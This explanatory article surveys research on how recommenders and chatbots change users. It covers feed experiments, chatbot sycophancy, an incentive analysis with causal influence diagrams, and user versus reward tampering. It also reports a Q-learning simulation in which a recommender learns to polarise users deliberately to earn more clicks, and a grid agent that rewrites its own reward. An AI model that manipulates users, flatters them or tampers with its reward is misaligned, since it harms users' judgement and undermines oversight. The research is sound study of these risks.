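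Adverts may affect continued use of a service much less than they affect clicking. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that altered their adverts. Hiding 82 per cent of adverts raised time on the platform by only 6 per cent. Replacing targeted adverts with untargeted ones sharply reduced clicks and also reduced long-run engagement. As at Google, the match between advert and user seems to have mattered, but the researchers' extension made these changes without reinforcement learning.

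### Feeds and political attitudes

Experiments on political attitudes have given less consistent results. In a study published in 2023, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the switch changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that varied how much users saw from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes. The feed experiment compared an existing ranking system with chronological order, so it did not isolate the effect of training by reinforcement learning.

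Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Because 76 per cent had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest had not, the researchers could test both switching the algorithm on for people who had been doing without it and switching it off for people who were used to it.

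The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
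| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on therefore changed users' policy preferences, their beliefs about current events and their use of the service, but not their party loyalty. The shifts were modest. One of the larger ones was a rise in negative sentiment towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from 33 to 41 per cent. Most of the change in attitudes appeared to be among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

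If the algorithm's effects were reversible, switching it off should have moved the combined attitudes by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, in a sample three times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The useful-item and hook-item example shows how an effect can last after its cause is removed. An experimenter who took hook items away from people already hooked would find them still hooked, and might wrongly conclude that hook items had no effect.

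On X, the effect persisted partly because of the accounts people followed. The algorithmic feed contained fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists than the chronological feed, and its political posts leaned more conservative. Among people newly exposed to it, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the newly exposed group had gone back to their chronological feeds, they would have seen 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. A system can therefore have a lasting influence on people partly by changing which accounts they follow, as well as by changing what they think.

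Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this also explains the null result at Meta, where the experiment switched an algorithm off for people already exposed to it. It may also explain why experiments that paid people to leave Facebook have found political effects, since leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and leaving during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the vote result did not meet the preregistered threshold for significance.

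But the people who started on X's chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and more educated on average, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on traits like these. They could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger wish for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to a new one. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also differed in their content and owners. The study compared X's ranking with time order, so it did not isolate the effect of how the ranking was trained. Because it surveyed people before they were free to leave their assigned feeds, it also can't show how long the new attitudes would last without the algorithm.

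Another experiment on X did change hostility between parties. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 US users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent their feeds to a language model, which identified posts expressing hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others for seven days. Two control groups kept their feeds in the original order.

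Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, summarises the shift as two points in either direction. By the researchers' comparison, American partisans took about three years to grow that much colder towards each other.

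Mood changed more, but only briefly. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when hostile posts were scarcer and rose by about 5 when they were more common. Sadness also fell and rose by about 4 points. When participants were asked after the study about their emotions over the past week, the groups did not differ significantly.

Neither intervention had a statistically significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, although the study could have missed small effects. So the feed changed people's feelings without clearly changing the quantities that companies commonly use as reward, and an agent rewarded for engagement would have had little to learn from. The researchers chose how to reorder the posts and did not use reinforcement learning.

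The two X experiments seem to conflict over hostility between parties. One plausible reason is that Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, cutting exposure to them by 91 per cent in one group, while switching to the algorithmic feed changes many things at once. For example, it makes both entertainment posts and activists' posts more common. Another possible reason is that a two-point reaction within a week might fade over seven weeks, even if exposure continues. Neither team tested these explanations against each other. Another experiment could also easily miss a two-point effect whose interval almost reaches zero.

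### Flattering answers and the user's judgement

In a conversation, a system responds to one person's account of their own life, so it can influence how they judge their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, is common. Across 11 language models, the models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did when responding to requests for advice and accounts of harmful acts. They also sided with the user in 51 per cent of disputes where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

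The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated both outcomes in the table below on scales from 1 to 7.

| Effect of an endorsing answer, compared with a critical one | Imagined disputes | Real conflict, live chat |
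|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

People's views therefore shifted less on their own conflicts than on imagined ones, but they did shift. People also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Telling them that an answer came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of the answer but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

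The comparison is limited by the lack of a neutral condition, which the researchers left out because readers often took neutral answers as approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that both chatbots in the live study were versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The gap of 1.04 is therefore between approval and disapproval, and some of it may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Some of the wish to return may also be a wish to avoid being scolded.

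The experiments also measured people's judgements soon after the answer or conversation, so they don't show whether the effect lasted until the next day. The return measure recorded only whether people intended to come back. Written instructions produced the difference between the chatbots, so that experiment shows how flattery affects people, whatever kind of training might produce it.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

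Repeated conversations can have effects that one conversation doesn't. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled the model's friendliness with a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers added to its internal activity. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, more humorous and more likely to talk about itself, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

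At first, people found the friendly models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. After twenty sessions the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly models less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. This looks like the boredom model, but attachment grew. Friendly models left people sadder when the weekly conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness increased over the month. People who had used them also reported wanting AI companionship in future more, again by about 6 points.

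Enjoyment and attachment are thus separate parts of the user's state, and a service's choice of reward determines which of them the system is rewarded for. Ratings after each chat would have shown the friendly models' appeal fading, while return visits might have shown the attachment growing. Kirk and colleagues did not observe voluntary return, however, because they measured people's stated wishes and paid them to keep coming back.

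Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate friendliness setting and fell when the model was at its warmest. People who had spent the month with friendly models also saw the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points, and were 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious.

A single conversation with a friendly model had no significant effect a month later on people's wish for companionship or their belief in AI consciousness. This suggests the effects depend on repetition, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-off or month-long study. They also didn't follow the daily users after the month ended, so it's unknown how long the attachment lasts. They set the model's friendliness directly, without reinforcement learning.

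Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. When the researchers tracked each person's enjoyment and attachment, 45 per cent came to like the chatbot more and miss it more, while 23 per cent came to miss it more but like it less. There was about one extra case of this second pattern for every 23 people who used a friendly model instead of a cold one. A month of friendly conversation did not detectably improve loneliness, mood disorders or general wellbeing.

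## When a learning system has an incentive to influence the user

In most of these experiments, people decided what to change and then measured how users responded. A further claim is that a learning system would find such changes by itself because they bring in more reward. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, popularised this claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he said social media algorithms already do this.

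Russell repeated the argument in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). He argued that a system gets the most clicks by sending people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone more susceptible to whatever it can send in future, rather than by just sending things that interest them. This time he qualified the claim that the algorithms have learned to do this, adding "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". He also said that outsiders can't check, because the records of users' behaviour are inaccessible.

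### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The reward counts something the user does.
2. What the user does depends on the user's state.
3. The system's actions change the user's state.
4. At least one state within the system's reach brings in enough extra reward to cover the cost of getting the user there.
5. Training credits actions with later reward.
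6. The learner can find the strategy.

If premises 1 to 5 are true, the optimal policy changes the user. This step is pure mathematics, and the useful-item and hook-item example is one instance of it. Premise 6 then leads from the optimal policy to the policy that a system really learns. The premises themselves are of different kinds:

| Premise | What settles it |
|---|---|
| 1. Reward counts behaviour | A design fact: the code that computes the reward |
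| 2. Behaviour depends on the user's state | The definition of "user's state" |
| 3. Actions change that state | Empirical: experiments on people |
| 4. Some change pays for itself | Arithmetic, once experiments have supplied the numbers |
| 5. Training credits later reward | A design fact: the training objective and any selection between models |
| 6. The learner can find the strategy | Theorems in idealised cases, otherwise tests of the trained system |

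A company might object to premise 1 that it counts clicks only because they indicate what people want, so a system that gets more clicks serves people better. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) call this assumption mistaken in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, because platforms infer what users want from what they do, yet many users seem to regret the time they spend. A company could use ratings or surveys instead, but giving a rating is also behaviour that depends on the user's state. The switch therefore changes which kinds of influence increase the reward, perhaps for the better, but it doesn't make the premise false.

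Premise 2 is true by definition. Clicks may depend mainly on the item and only slightly on the person, but that would be a reason to doubt premise 4, because a system would then have less to gain from changing people.

One objection to premise 3 is that people are hard to change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) suggests that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds detected no change in political attitudes, which fits this view. Russell replies that hundreds of nudges a day, for days on end, can change someone a lot, but this holds only if the nudges add up instead of fading or cancelling out.

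A change in a habit, a level of trust or a list of followed accounts is enough to satisfy the premise, even if the user's deepest convictions stay the same. The studies at Google and on X found changes of this kind that outlasted the treatment. Tastes can also shift a little. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), recommendation cues altered people's preferences for songs, particularly when they trusted the system. The premise also covers changes that few people would mind. Introducing listeners to a singer they hadn't heard of changes what they know and leads to later clicks, even if they would have liked the singer all along.

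### What a change has to pay

Premise 4 carries most of the weight. Suppose it takes n steps to change a user, each of which costs c in immediate reward compared with serving the user as they are. The changed user then yields g more per step for good. Adding up the discounted costs and gains, changing the user pays when

γⁿ > c/(c + g).

In the hook example, n = 1, c = 0.2 and g = 0.3, so γ must exceed 0.4. If the change instead takes 50 steps, each of which lowers reward by 0.1, and then yields only 0.02 more reward per step, γ must exceed about 0.996.

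For real people, g may be tiny and c large, because a service may gain far more by matching someone's present tastes than by reshaping them. The usual reply is that some people are easier to please than others. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, argue that training over long horizons gives a system a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

A system could have an incentive to influence users if making their tastes more predictable would get it more clicks. Suppose a reader is in the mood for politics on half of all days and for sport on the rest, and clicks 80 per cent of items that suit the mood and 20 per cent of those that don't. A system that can't tell the days apart gets clicks on 50 per cent of items. If the reader came to care only about politics, the system could get clicks on 80 per cent. More predictable users don't always click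 more, though, since someone who never clicks anything is perfectly predictable.

There is little evidence that real changes in users increase reward in this way. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, feelings changed without a detectable change in engagement, so g was either close to zero or too small to detect.

The presence of polarised users also doesn't confirm the argument. If inflammatory posts get more clicks straight away, c is zero or negative, and even a myopic system will show them. Its users may then become more extreme as a by-product. To confirm Russell's account, researchers would need to find a system that gives up immediate clicks in order to change a user.

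### Whether training finds it

Many recommenders don't satisfy premise 5, because they predict the next click and ignore what follows. But companies adopt reinforcement learning precisely to count later reward, and Kasirzadeh and Evans say Facebook has begun to use it. Even a model that ignores later reward can be part of a slower process that selects models by their long-run results, so engineers have to examine the whole process and not just one model's objective.

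The objection to premise 6 is that slow, noisy effects on people are hard to learn. Learning from logged data adds another obstacle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), describing YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender, explains that the method requires the old policy to have had some chance of showing every video the new policy might show. If the old policy never showed the items that change people, the logs contain no record of their effects. The YouTube system's reported effects on watch time were also below 1 per cent, which gives no sign that it found a powerful way of changing viewers. However, the tests compared individual components with a control that kept improving, so they don't measure the recommender's total effect.

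Defenders of the argument can reply that simple learners do find such strategies in simulations, and that more capable learners should be able to find weaker effects.

### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

In this argument, a behaviour is *incentivised* when it would raise the measured objective, whether or not the learner finds it. The incentive depends on both the objective and the environment, and the system need not have any motive or plan. An incentive can be direct or instrumental. Sparr trained simulated recommenders on rewards designed to encourage changes in users' political beliefs, so the incentive was direct. In Russell's argument, the incentive is instrumental because the reward counts only clicks and changing the user is a means of getting them.

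Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used *causal influence diagrams* to make the instrumental case precise. These diagrams have a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct effect. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for all other variables. An arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides.

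Kasirzadeh and Evans drew a diagram of this kind for a media recommender. Each time step t has four variables, written here as:

- A_t, the recommendation;
- O_t, the user's opinions and interests, which the system does not record;
- S_t, the recorded state, including recent clicks;
- R_t, the reward, which depends on how the record changed from S_t to S_(t+1).

The recommendation, the old record and the user's opinions all affect the next record. The recommendation also affects the user's next opinions.

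Suppose an article gets a reader interested in politics, as in Bob's case, and the reader clicks on a second political article at the next step. In the diagram, this is the path

A₁ → O₂ → S₃ → R₂.

A shorter path, A₁ → S₂ → R₁, represents a click on the first article. The designers want the system to earn reward along this path, by recommending things people will click, but they may not want it to earn reward by changing the reader's opinions.

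Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a reward. Here such a chain runs through O₂ but not through O₁, the opinions the reader arrived with. The agent might get more reward if it could choose those opinions too, but its recommendation comes too late to affect them.

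The path's three arrows match the first three premises. A₁ → O₂ means that actions change the user's state, O₂ → S₃ means that behaviour depends on that state, and S₃ → R₂ means that the reward counts behaviour. Premise 5 determines whether R₂ affects the choice of A₁. A myopic agent chooses A₁ to maximise R₁ alone, and no path runs through the reader's changed opinions to R₁, so the agent has no incentive to change them. It would have one if each step lasted long enough for a single recommendation both to change a reader's mind and to collect the resulting clicks.

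The test is conclusive only when there is no path, because then no choice of numbers can create an incentive. When there is a path, some choice of numbers does, but the real numbers may not. The diagram contains no quantities, so it cannot settle premise 4. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strength of incentives, and that an analyst has to know the causal relationships before drawing the diagram.

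### The exact definition

To define the incentive itself, Everitt and colleagues compare two rewards. Let U be the total reward when the agent acts optimally. Let X_d be the value that some variable X, such as the user's opinion, would have taken under another decision d. Then U_(X_d) is the reward the agent would get if it kept its actual decision but X took the value X_d. For some decision d, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if every optimal policy gives

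E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take into account what the agent knows when it decides.

An example with invented numbers makes this easier to follow. A service shows a reader a batch of posts, either political or apolitical. Political posts leave the reader agitated, and apolitical posts leave the reader calm. The chance of a click on each post depends on both the post and the mood:

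| | Calm reader | Agitated reader |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Apolitical posts | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The optimal choice is political posts, which agitate the reader and then get clicks 60 per cent of the time. If the service still showed political posts but the reader had the mood that apolitical posts would have produced, the click rate would fall to 40 per cent. The two rewards differ, so the service has an incentive to influence the reader's mood, and the difference of 0.20 is the part of the reward that comes through that mood. Without this effect, apolitical posts would have been the better choice.

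If calm readers clicked on political posts 55 per cent of the time, the two rewards would still differ, so there would still be an incentive. But the service would do best to show political posts even if no post agitated anybody. A system can therefore have an incentive to influence someone even when that influence doesn't explain what it does.

The definition also covers influence that lowers reward. If calm readers clicked on political posts 70 per cent of the time, agitating them would reduce clicks, yet political posts would remain the optimal choice and the two rewards would still differ. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore also use a stricter term. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to influence a variable in a certain way if it has a control incentive on the variable and influencing it that way raises the agent's expected reward.

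Neither term covers side effects. A policy may agitate every reader even though agitation earns no reward, in which case the agent has no incentive to influence their mood. Removing an incentive therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will leave people unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, with a person's political beliefs as a possible example. They argue that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm.

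### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use these ideas to define user tampering in two ways. Tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if it has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions at one or more time steps. This definition describes the problem the recommender is trained on, and corresponds roughly to premises 1 to 5.

A recommender *exploits* tampering if its learned policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Both definitions hold for the table's original numbers, because the service would switch to apolitical posts if it had no such influence. With 0.55 in place of 0.40, tampering would be learnable, but an optimal recommender would not exploit it.

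The second definition is clear but hard to apply. Nobody can train a recommender on real people whom recommendations can't influence, so the comparison requires a simulation. Two training runs may also differ by chance in a few states, so a convincing test would compare many runs in each world.

Neither definition mentions harm, so deciding which influences are objectionable takes a separate judgement.

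### Why user tampering is not reward tampering

User tampering resembles *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want only diamonds in the goal area. The reward function has one number for rocks and one for diamonds, each set to +1 or −1, and the agent can flip a number by stepping on a particular square. The optimal policy for an ordinary agent is to set both numbers to +1 and then collect rocks as well as diamonds.

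They suggest that social media algorithms that influence users' emotions to get more likes, if such algorithms exist, would be a present-day example. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree with this classification. In a typical recommender, the reward function is a fixed rule, such as 1 for a click, and it stays the same when the user changes. The user's probability of clicking changes instead. If a reader's chance of clicking on a political article rises from 0.3 to 0.6, a click still earns 1, but the recommendation leads to a click twice as often. The system has acted on the transition function, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering a form of *transition tampering*.

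The distinction matters because the remedies for reward tampering rest on assumptions about where the hidden quantities sit. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, three of these remedies do not carry over:

- A *time-inconsistency-considering* agent judges future events by its present reward function, while allowing for the fact that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. It therefore tends to protect its reward function from change.
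- A *direct learning* agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown, and uses people's feedback only as evidence about it.
- A *counterfactual* agent uses the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy.

All three require the hidden quantity to be *uninformative*, meaning that it has no effect on how the recorded state changes. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, what the designers want has no effect on where the diamonds are. In a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's interests, which directly affect the next click. The designers could break this link only by leaving clicks and similar behaviour out of the recorded state. But then the learner could no longer connect its recommendations with their results, so there would be little point in using reinforcement learning.

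A fourth remedy, the *time-inconsistency-ignoring* agent, has better prospects. This agent chooses each action as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, so it gains nothing by changing or protecting that function. The remedy allows the hidden quantity to be informative, but it requires the reward function to be *private*, meaning the function has no direct effect on the state. A user's actual interests do not meet that condition either, so the reward has to come from something else, such as a stored model of the user.

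In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose a design of this kind. They would train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks it gets. The system still has an incentive to find items the user would like, but changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward, because the changed opinions don't affect the predicted clicks. The model has to predict how the user, with their original preferences, would respond to each item on its own. If engineers fitted it to clicks that earlier recommendations had influenced, they would build that influence back into the reward.

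Kasirzadeh and Evans see two difficulties: the model of the user would need to be very detailed, and it would go out of date. If someone became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, a recommender using the old model would keep withholding political articles. To update the model safely, engineers would have to separate changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway.

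The classification also depends partly on how designers describe the problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify reward-function tampering from an MDP alone, because someone first has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function. If a company defined a good answer by users' own verdicts, changing their standards would look much more like reward tampering. Influence would lead to the same extra reward under either description, but the analyst would have to check different assumptions before choosing a remedy.

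### A simulation of political recommendations

To test whether a learner would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a small political news service. In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A click earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last item counts for about 97 per cent as much as a click on the first.

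The recommender's record contains six numbers: how many items it has shown from each source, and how many of those the user clicked. It has no direct information about the user's politics. There are five types of user, with these starting probabilities of a click:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
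| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Items from the opposing side polarise these users. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users who see left-wing items. No click probability can exceed 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, though they describe their version as greatly simplified.

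For a strong-left user whose type is already known, whether polarising increases total clicks depends on the size of the factor. Thirty left-wing items would bring 12 clicks on average. If the factor were always 1.1, seven right-wing items would raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing items from 0.40 to the cap of 0.75. Those seven items would bring 0.7 clicks on average and the 23 left-wing items after them would bring 17.25, for a total of about 18. If the factor were below about 1.026, the best plan would be to show only left-wing items.

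Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning with a table instead of a neural network. They reasoned that the table version provably converges to the optimal policy, whereas a network might settle on a harmless policy just because it failed to find a better one. Strictly, the guarantee doesn't apply, because the state is not quite Markov. Its six numbers don't record the order of events, and a click before polarisation gives different information about a user's type from a click after it.

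After training, they ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, the policy had three phases:

1. *Profiling*: in about the first quarter of the episode, it recommended mostly left-wing and centrist items, and the user's responses indicated their politics.
2. *Polarising*: in the second quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing items, although these users rarely clicked on them.
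3. *Satisfying*: in the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing items, which the users were now more likely to click.

The policy treated right-wing users the same way with left and right swapped, so it was not simply pushing everyone to the left. The polarisation rule doesn't apply to centrist users, so the recommender had nothing to gain from showing them items they disliked, and its recommendations stayed close to their original tastes.

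The strategy also transferred to four types of user that had not appeared in training. One was an extreme left-wing user, who started with a 0.50 chance of clicking on left-wing items and 0.05 for everything else. The same three phases appeared. Repeated training runs converged on nearly the same policy.

In the polarising phase, the recommender gives up immediate clicks and gets more later, as Russell's argument predicts and as a myopic system would not do. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation requires training a second agent in a world without influence, which they did not do. The recommender might therefore have shown some of the right-wing items to confirm a user's profile. But it showed many of them, and none to centrists, so polarisation is the more likely explanation.

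We can learn little about real services from the simulation, because the researchers built polarisation into the users. They also chose a long horizon, a reward that counts clicks, and an effect large enough for polarising users to increase the summed reward. These choices made premises 1 to 5 true, so the experiment tested only premise 6, on a small problem with a strong and immediate effect.

Tampering may also have added little to the recommender's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude baseline policy got similar total reward by recommending at random for the first ten steps and then sticking with whichever source had the best click rate so far. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy even though a much less manipulative one would have done about as well. A more hopeful reading is that a small penalty on influence might be enough to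 make the safer policy the better one.

But the baseline also influenced users. On average, just over three of its ten random items came from the side opposed to a left-wing or right-wing user. With a factor of 1.1, those items alone would raise a strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing items from 0.40 to about 0.55. Some of the baseline's reward therefore came from accidentally polarising users, and the comparison doesn't show how much reward a policy could get without influencing them.

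The simulated users were also simpler than real ones in ways that favour the strategy. Only recommendations changed their views, and they could not leave, however many unwelcome items they saw. Sparr's later simulation allowed users to leave, and Sparr states that the work was not meant to prove that such tampering is happening now.

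## How the optimisation horizon affects influence

The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation accepted fewer clicks early in an episode to get more of them later. One safeguard is to make the agent myopic, so that it gains nothing from a user who clicks more next week. This works in the hook example, where any discount factor below 0.4 leads the agent to show useful items, because a hook item reduces clicks at first and increases them only later. However, myopia does not discourage harmful actions that increase clicks immediately, and some do so even though they reduce clicks later.

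### Adding a clickbait item

Suppose the service can also show a *clickbait* item, whose headline promises more than the article delivers. A casual user clicks it with probability 0.7. As with the hook item, just seeing it changes the user, who from then on distrusts the service and clicks any item with probability 0.2. Hooked users click on clickbait no more often than casual users.

Clickbait earns 0.7 at once and 0.2 at every later step:

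value of clickbait = 0.7 + 0.2γ/(1 − γ).

Showing useful items for ever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). Multiplying this value and that of clickbait by 1 − γ shows that clickbait is worth more when 0.7 − 0.5γ > 0.5, which means γ < 0.4. The hook item is worth more than useful items when γ > 0.4. One of the two bad actions is therefore worth more than useful items at every discount factor except 0.4, where all three are worth the same.

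| Discount factor γ | Useful | Hook | Clickbait (0.7) | Milder clickbait (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 2.50 | 2.35 |

The two thresholds coincide only because of the numbers chosen. If casual users click on clickbait with probability 0.55, as in the last column, it wins only when γ is below 1/7. Between 1/7 and 0.4, useful items are best. In general, if users click clickbait with probability b and click everything with probability d once they distrust the service, clickbait beats useful items when

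γ < (b − u)/(b − d),

where u is again the click probability for useful items. A safe band exists only if this threshold lies below the one for the hook item.

To place γ inside the band, engineers would need to know how people behave after changes that the service can't observe directly. The band also differs from person to person. At γ = 0.3, the agent would show useful items to someone who clicks on clickbait 55 per cent of the time, but clickbait to someone who clicks on it 70 per cent of the time.

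With a fixed horizon and no discounting, distrust that sets in after the last step does not reduce the agent's summed reward. If clickbait again gets 0.7 clicks on average, the best plan for one step is to show clickbait. For two steps, it is to show a useful item and then clickbait, which gets 1.2 clicks on average, compared with 1.1 for two hook items. For three or more steps, the best plan is hooking.

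In their 2024 paper on people whose preferences change, Carroll and colleagues find the same last-step effect in their own clickbait example. They also point out that "horizon" can mean either the length of an episode or how far ahead a continuously running agent looks. In our example, a two-step episode ends with a distrustful user. But a continuously running agent that looks two steps ahead and replans after every step only ever shows useful items. It always plans a useful item now and clickbait next, then postpones the clickbait when the next step arrives.

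### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers had drawn conflicting conclusions about how the optimisation horizon affects influence. Some recommended keeping systems myopic, others gave examples of influence that increases reward within a single step, and a talk about YouTube's recommender suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

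A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If teaching someone a difficult idea or shifting their tastes takes N steps, an agent trained on episodes shorter than N steps can't complete the process during training, so it can't learn that doing so yields more reward.

A longer horizon also gives the agent more time to make up for the reward it loses by influencing the user. Hooking takes a single step, so even an agent with a horizon of one could do it, but hooking reduces the total clicks the agent counts unless its horizon includes at least one more step.

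A longer horizon can also make an agent account for long-term harm. A myopic agent optimises for the clicks that clickbait brings, regardless of the distrust that follows. A longer horizon helps only when the harm eventually lowers the reward. If people regret a habit but keep clicking, their regret doesn't lower the reward, so extending the horizon doesn't help.

The three effects can occur one after another as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's examples, leaving a person alone earns a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative.

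| Horizon | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can't change the person in time |
| 2 to 5 | The agent can change the person, but it doesn't pay |
| 6 to 15 | Changing the person is the best policy |
| 16 or more | Changing the person no longer pays |

At a horizon of 6, influencing the person earns a total reward of 10, while leaving them alone earns 6. At a horizon of 16, influence earns 15 and leaving them alone earns 16. The researchers also construct an artificial case in which influence is the best policy at every odd horizon but never at an even one, though they expect such alternation to be very rare in practice.

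A real service can influence people in many ways at once, each with its own thresholds. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical service that lengthens its horizon to get rid of clickbait, but this makes it worthwhile to foster addiction. Shortening the horizon again would bring back the clickbait. They write that it is still an open empirical question whether the reinforcement learning recommenders now in use discover harmful long-term strategies.

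### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

For long horizons, Carroll and colleagues prove a general result, their Theorem 1. It concerns a *dynamic-reward MDP* (DR-MDP), meaning an MDP in which the person's reward function can change and the agent can influence the change. The agent maximises the sum of rewards, with each reward judged by the person as they are at that moment. The theorem makes four assumptions:

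- There are finitely many states and actions, and every action has a certain outcome.
- The person has two possible reward functions and starts with the original one.
- The person switches to the other only if the agent takes a particular "influence action" in a state it can reach.
- The switch is permanent.

If some policy can earn a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed person than the best average any policy can earn without ever changing them, then all optimal policies change the person whenever the horizon is long enough.

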